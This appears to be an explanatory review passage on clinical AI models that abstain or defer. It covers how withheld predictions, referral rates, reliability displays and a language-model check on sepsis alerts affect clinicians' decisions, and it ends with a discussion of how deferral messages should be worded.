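### When a model withholds its wrong predictions

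Researchers studying abstention often calculate the combined performance of a model and a clinician from stored decisions, assuming that when the model abstains, the clinician decides as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, mostly in hospital medicine, from nine US states.

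The clinicians read case descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none. For each condition, the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to a version that withheld doubtful ones. In place of a withheld prediction, the screen displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

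The software used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. It withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about nine in ten withheld predictions were wrong. No real uncertainty score is this good, but the design separates clinicians' reactions from the quality of the score. The table shows the results for the conditions the model usually got wrong.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
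|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more needless treatment and miss more needed treatment, an effect of automation bias, which is relying on a model's output when it is wrong. Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI.

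The two kinds of wrong prediction help explain this difference. Hiding a wrong prediction that pneumonia was likely removed a reason to give antibiotics. Hiding a wrong prediction that pneumonia was unlikely should have removed a reason to withhold them, but clinicians were just as likely to leave the patient untreated as when they saw it.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to other conditions. If the software rated heart failure as likely and deferred on pneumonia, a clinician might settle on heart failure and stop looking. Before the AI cases, everyone in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but this did not prevent the effect.

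Experience with decision support tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was small, and its members were older and more often physicians, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. Tiredness can't explain why the two AI groups differed in needless treatment, because both saw their AI cases at the same stage. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17) or saw every prediction (1.20). So abstention didn't bring them the relief that Wolczynski and colleagues found among self-rated financial experts.

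Simulations can't detect this kind of reaction. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department records from two institutions to simulate hiding predictions that a second model flagged as unreliable. When the prediction model was more accurate than clinicians, hiding these predictions led to better decisions than clinicians had made alone. But the simulated clinicians kept their original decision whenever the software hid a prediction. They also followed the model only when it rated a patient as sicker than they had, so false reassurance never misled them. Both assumptions rule out the extra missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues observed.

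### When more referrals lower accuracy

Referring more cases to clinicians can eventually worsen the combined results of the model and clinicians, even if the clinicians ignore the fact that the model has abstained. Konuk, Welch and colleagues showed this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients, tissue results that gave the correct diagnosis, and stored readings from 66 doctors, about 14 for each exam. They calculated what would have happened if a model had read the cases it was most certain about and doctors had read the rest.

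Sending some cases to doctors worked better than relying on either the model or the doctors alone. Doctors were more accurate than the model when it was uncertain but less accurate when it was confident, so sending them the confident cases added errors. A hypothetical example with 1,000 patients, sorted into four equal groups by the model's certainty, shows how this works.

| Model's certainty | Model's errors | Doctors' errors | Total errors if doctors read this group and all less certain ones |
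|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 of 250 | 75 of 250 | 160 |
| Second lowest | 50 of 250 | 45 of 250 | 155 |
| Second highest | 25 of 250 | 30 of 250 | 160 |
| Highest | 10 of 250 | 20 of 250 | 170 |

With no referrals, the model makes 185 errors. The first 250 referrals prevent 25 of them, or one for every ten reviews. The next 250 prevent only five, or one for every 50 reviews, and any further referrals add errors. A hospital might reasonably stop at 250 referrals, even though errors are lowest at 500. If extra reviews made the doctors tired and less accurate, the best number of referrals would be lower still.

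In the ultrasound data, the best referral rate depended on the uncertainty method and on where the images came from. On familiar images, the system did best with one method when doctors read 40% of cases, and with another when they read 5%. On images from unfamiliar devices, the combined system's F1 score was about 4% higher than the score of doctors or the model alone, and doctors read a quarter of the cases.

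All the scores came from the model's output, so the study doesn't show how an internal signal would perform. The doctors also gave their readings without knowing that a model had flagged the case as difficult. In practice, being told this could change their decisions, as it did for the clinicians treating respiratory failure.

### Showing reliability instead of abstaining

Software can also show every prediction with some information about how much to trust it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 members of the public, who guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how often it had been right about similar people.

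The researchers grouped similar people by training a decision tree to separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Each branch ended in one group, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for that group, such as 82.5%. This resembles the earlier method of matching distances to error rates, except that it uses characteristics such as age and education instead of hidden features.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
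|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only participants who saw the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar people did significantly better than people without AI, and the two figures worked about equally well. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, these groups were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low. But when the figure was high, the odds of following a wrong prediction nearly tripled with confidence and nearly doubled with accuracy on similar people.

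*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical article by members of the same team, recommends showing clinicians how a model performed on similar past cases. According to the abstract, this was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support such a strong claim. Participants who saw accuracy on similar people still followed confident errors more often than those who saw no reliability figure, and the difference from the confidence group was not statistically significant. Participants also learned the right answer after every guess, which clinicians rarely do.

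Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested a display built on internal signals. They converted scores from Mahalanobis distances and Gram matrices to a 0-to-100 scale, on which 95% of familiar cases would get at least 90. They showed 192 members of the public simulated results from health apps that used skin photographs, lung sounds or movement data. Seeing the number made people trust results with high scores more and results with low scores less. It had a smaller effect on whether they would base a medical decision on the result.

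The study didn't check whether those decisions were right, and the display could mislead. Park and colleagues called the number a "confidence score", but it measures only how familiar the input looks. In a separate test, their skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on familiar photographs to 74% on photographs from another collection. A Mahalanobis threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted about 90% of those from the other collection. So most photographs in that collection would have scored 90 or more, although the classifier got about a quarter of the collection wrong.

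### Using a second model to check uncertain cases

Software can do some of the checking if clinicians have little time for it. COMPOSER-LLM, the version of COMPOSER that also uses clinical notes, alerts nurses immediately if the sepsis risk score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model first searches the patient's notes for about 50 signs and test results, such as fever or a positive blood culture. It searches for each one three times and keeps the majority answer.

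A separate calculation uses these findings to rank 19 conditions by likelihood, including sepsis and others that can resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. The software raises an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested this on past emergency patients who had at least one risk score above 0.5. COMPOSER alone, with its usual cutoff of 0.6, had a positive predictive value of 22.6% and a sensitivity of 72.9%. Adding the language model raised the predictive value to 52.9% and left sensitivity nearly the same, at 72.1%. For 20 such patients, this would reduce false alarms from 18 a day to about four. Results were similar in a six-week test on new patients, during which nurses did not see the alerts.

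The researchers' method of counting alerts inflates the predictive value. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. A patient without sepsis could therefore trigger an alert that didn't count as false. A predictive value of 52.9% means 89 false alerts for every 100 correct ones. If the count left out another 50 false alerts, the true value would be 42%. A simpler version that estimated only the likelihood of sepsis, without ranking other conditions, had a predictive value of 31.9%.

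Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two physicians among the study's authors reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared.

The system used the language model only about ten times a day, so the extra computing was modest. The check can't begin until someone has started writing a note, which can cause delays.

The band between 0.5 and 0.75 is based on COMPOSER's output score, not on an internal signal. If COMPOSER gives a septic patient a score of 0.2, the language model doesn't process the patient's notes. COMPOSER gives no risk score to patients it rejects as indeterminate, so they apparently don't reach the language model either. Sending those cases to the language model would be a way to follow up on abstentions without adding to nurses' work, but the study didn't test this.

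### What a deferral message should contain

When a case does go to a clinician, the wording of the message can affect the decision. A message for an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine might read:

> The model gave no estimate for pneumonia. Pneumonia has not been ruled out. This X-ray comes from a type of machine missing from the model's training data. Please check the image before deciding on antibiotics.

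The second sentence addresses the misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues suspected. Repeating that sentence in every message might work better than the single check before their AI cases, but no study seems to have tried it.

*Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* reports that 95% of 171 physicians thought it was important to understand the criteria behind a prediction, and 75% wanted a percentage of certainty. These are stated preferences, and they don't establish whether such information would improve decisions. The reason for a model's output may also be hard to provide. Software can easily report that three blood results are missing, but a large distance in hidden features doesn't by itself show whether the scanner or the patient is unusual.

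A raw distance means little to a clinician, so the system could instead show how accurate it has been on similar past cases. The best evidence for this is the income experiment, in which showing this accuracy helped people about as much as showing ordinary confidence did. The system should also show the number of past cases, because "right in 9 of 10" is much weaker evidence than "right in 900 of 1,000".

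Researchers also haven't settled whether the message should include the model's uncertain prediction. Readers in the small spine-report pilot became more accurate when they saw the prediction along with reasons for and against it. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians who saw wrong predictions gave more unnecessary treatment than those who saw a deferral. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which message is better. In particular, the respiratory predictions were nearly all wrong, while a real deferral rule would also withhold many correct ones.

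The request to check the image gives the clinician a specific task, but its effect is also untested. A hospital could compare messages with and without the request on stored cases before using either version with patients. It should count missed and needless treatments separately, because a change in one may not show up in overall accuracy. In the respiratory failure experiment, accuracy with deferrals was not significantly lower than without AI, but missed treatments increased significantly.
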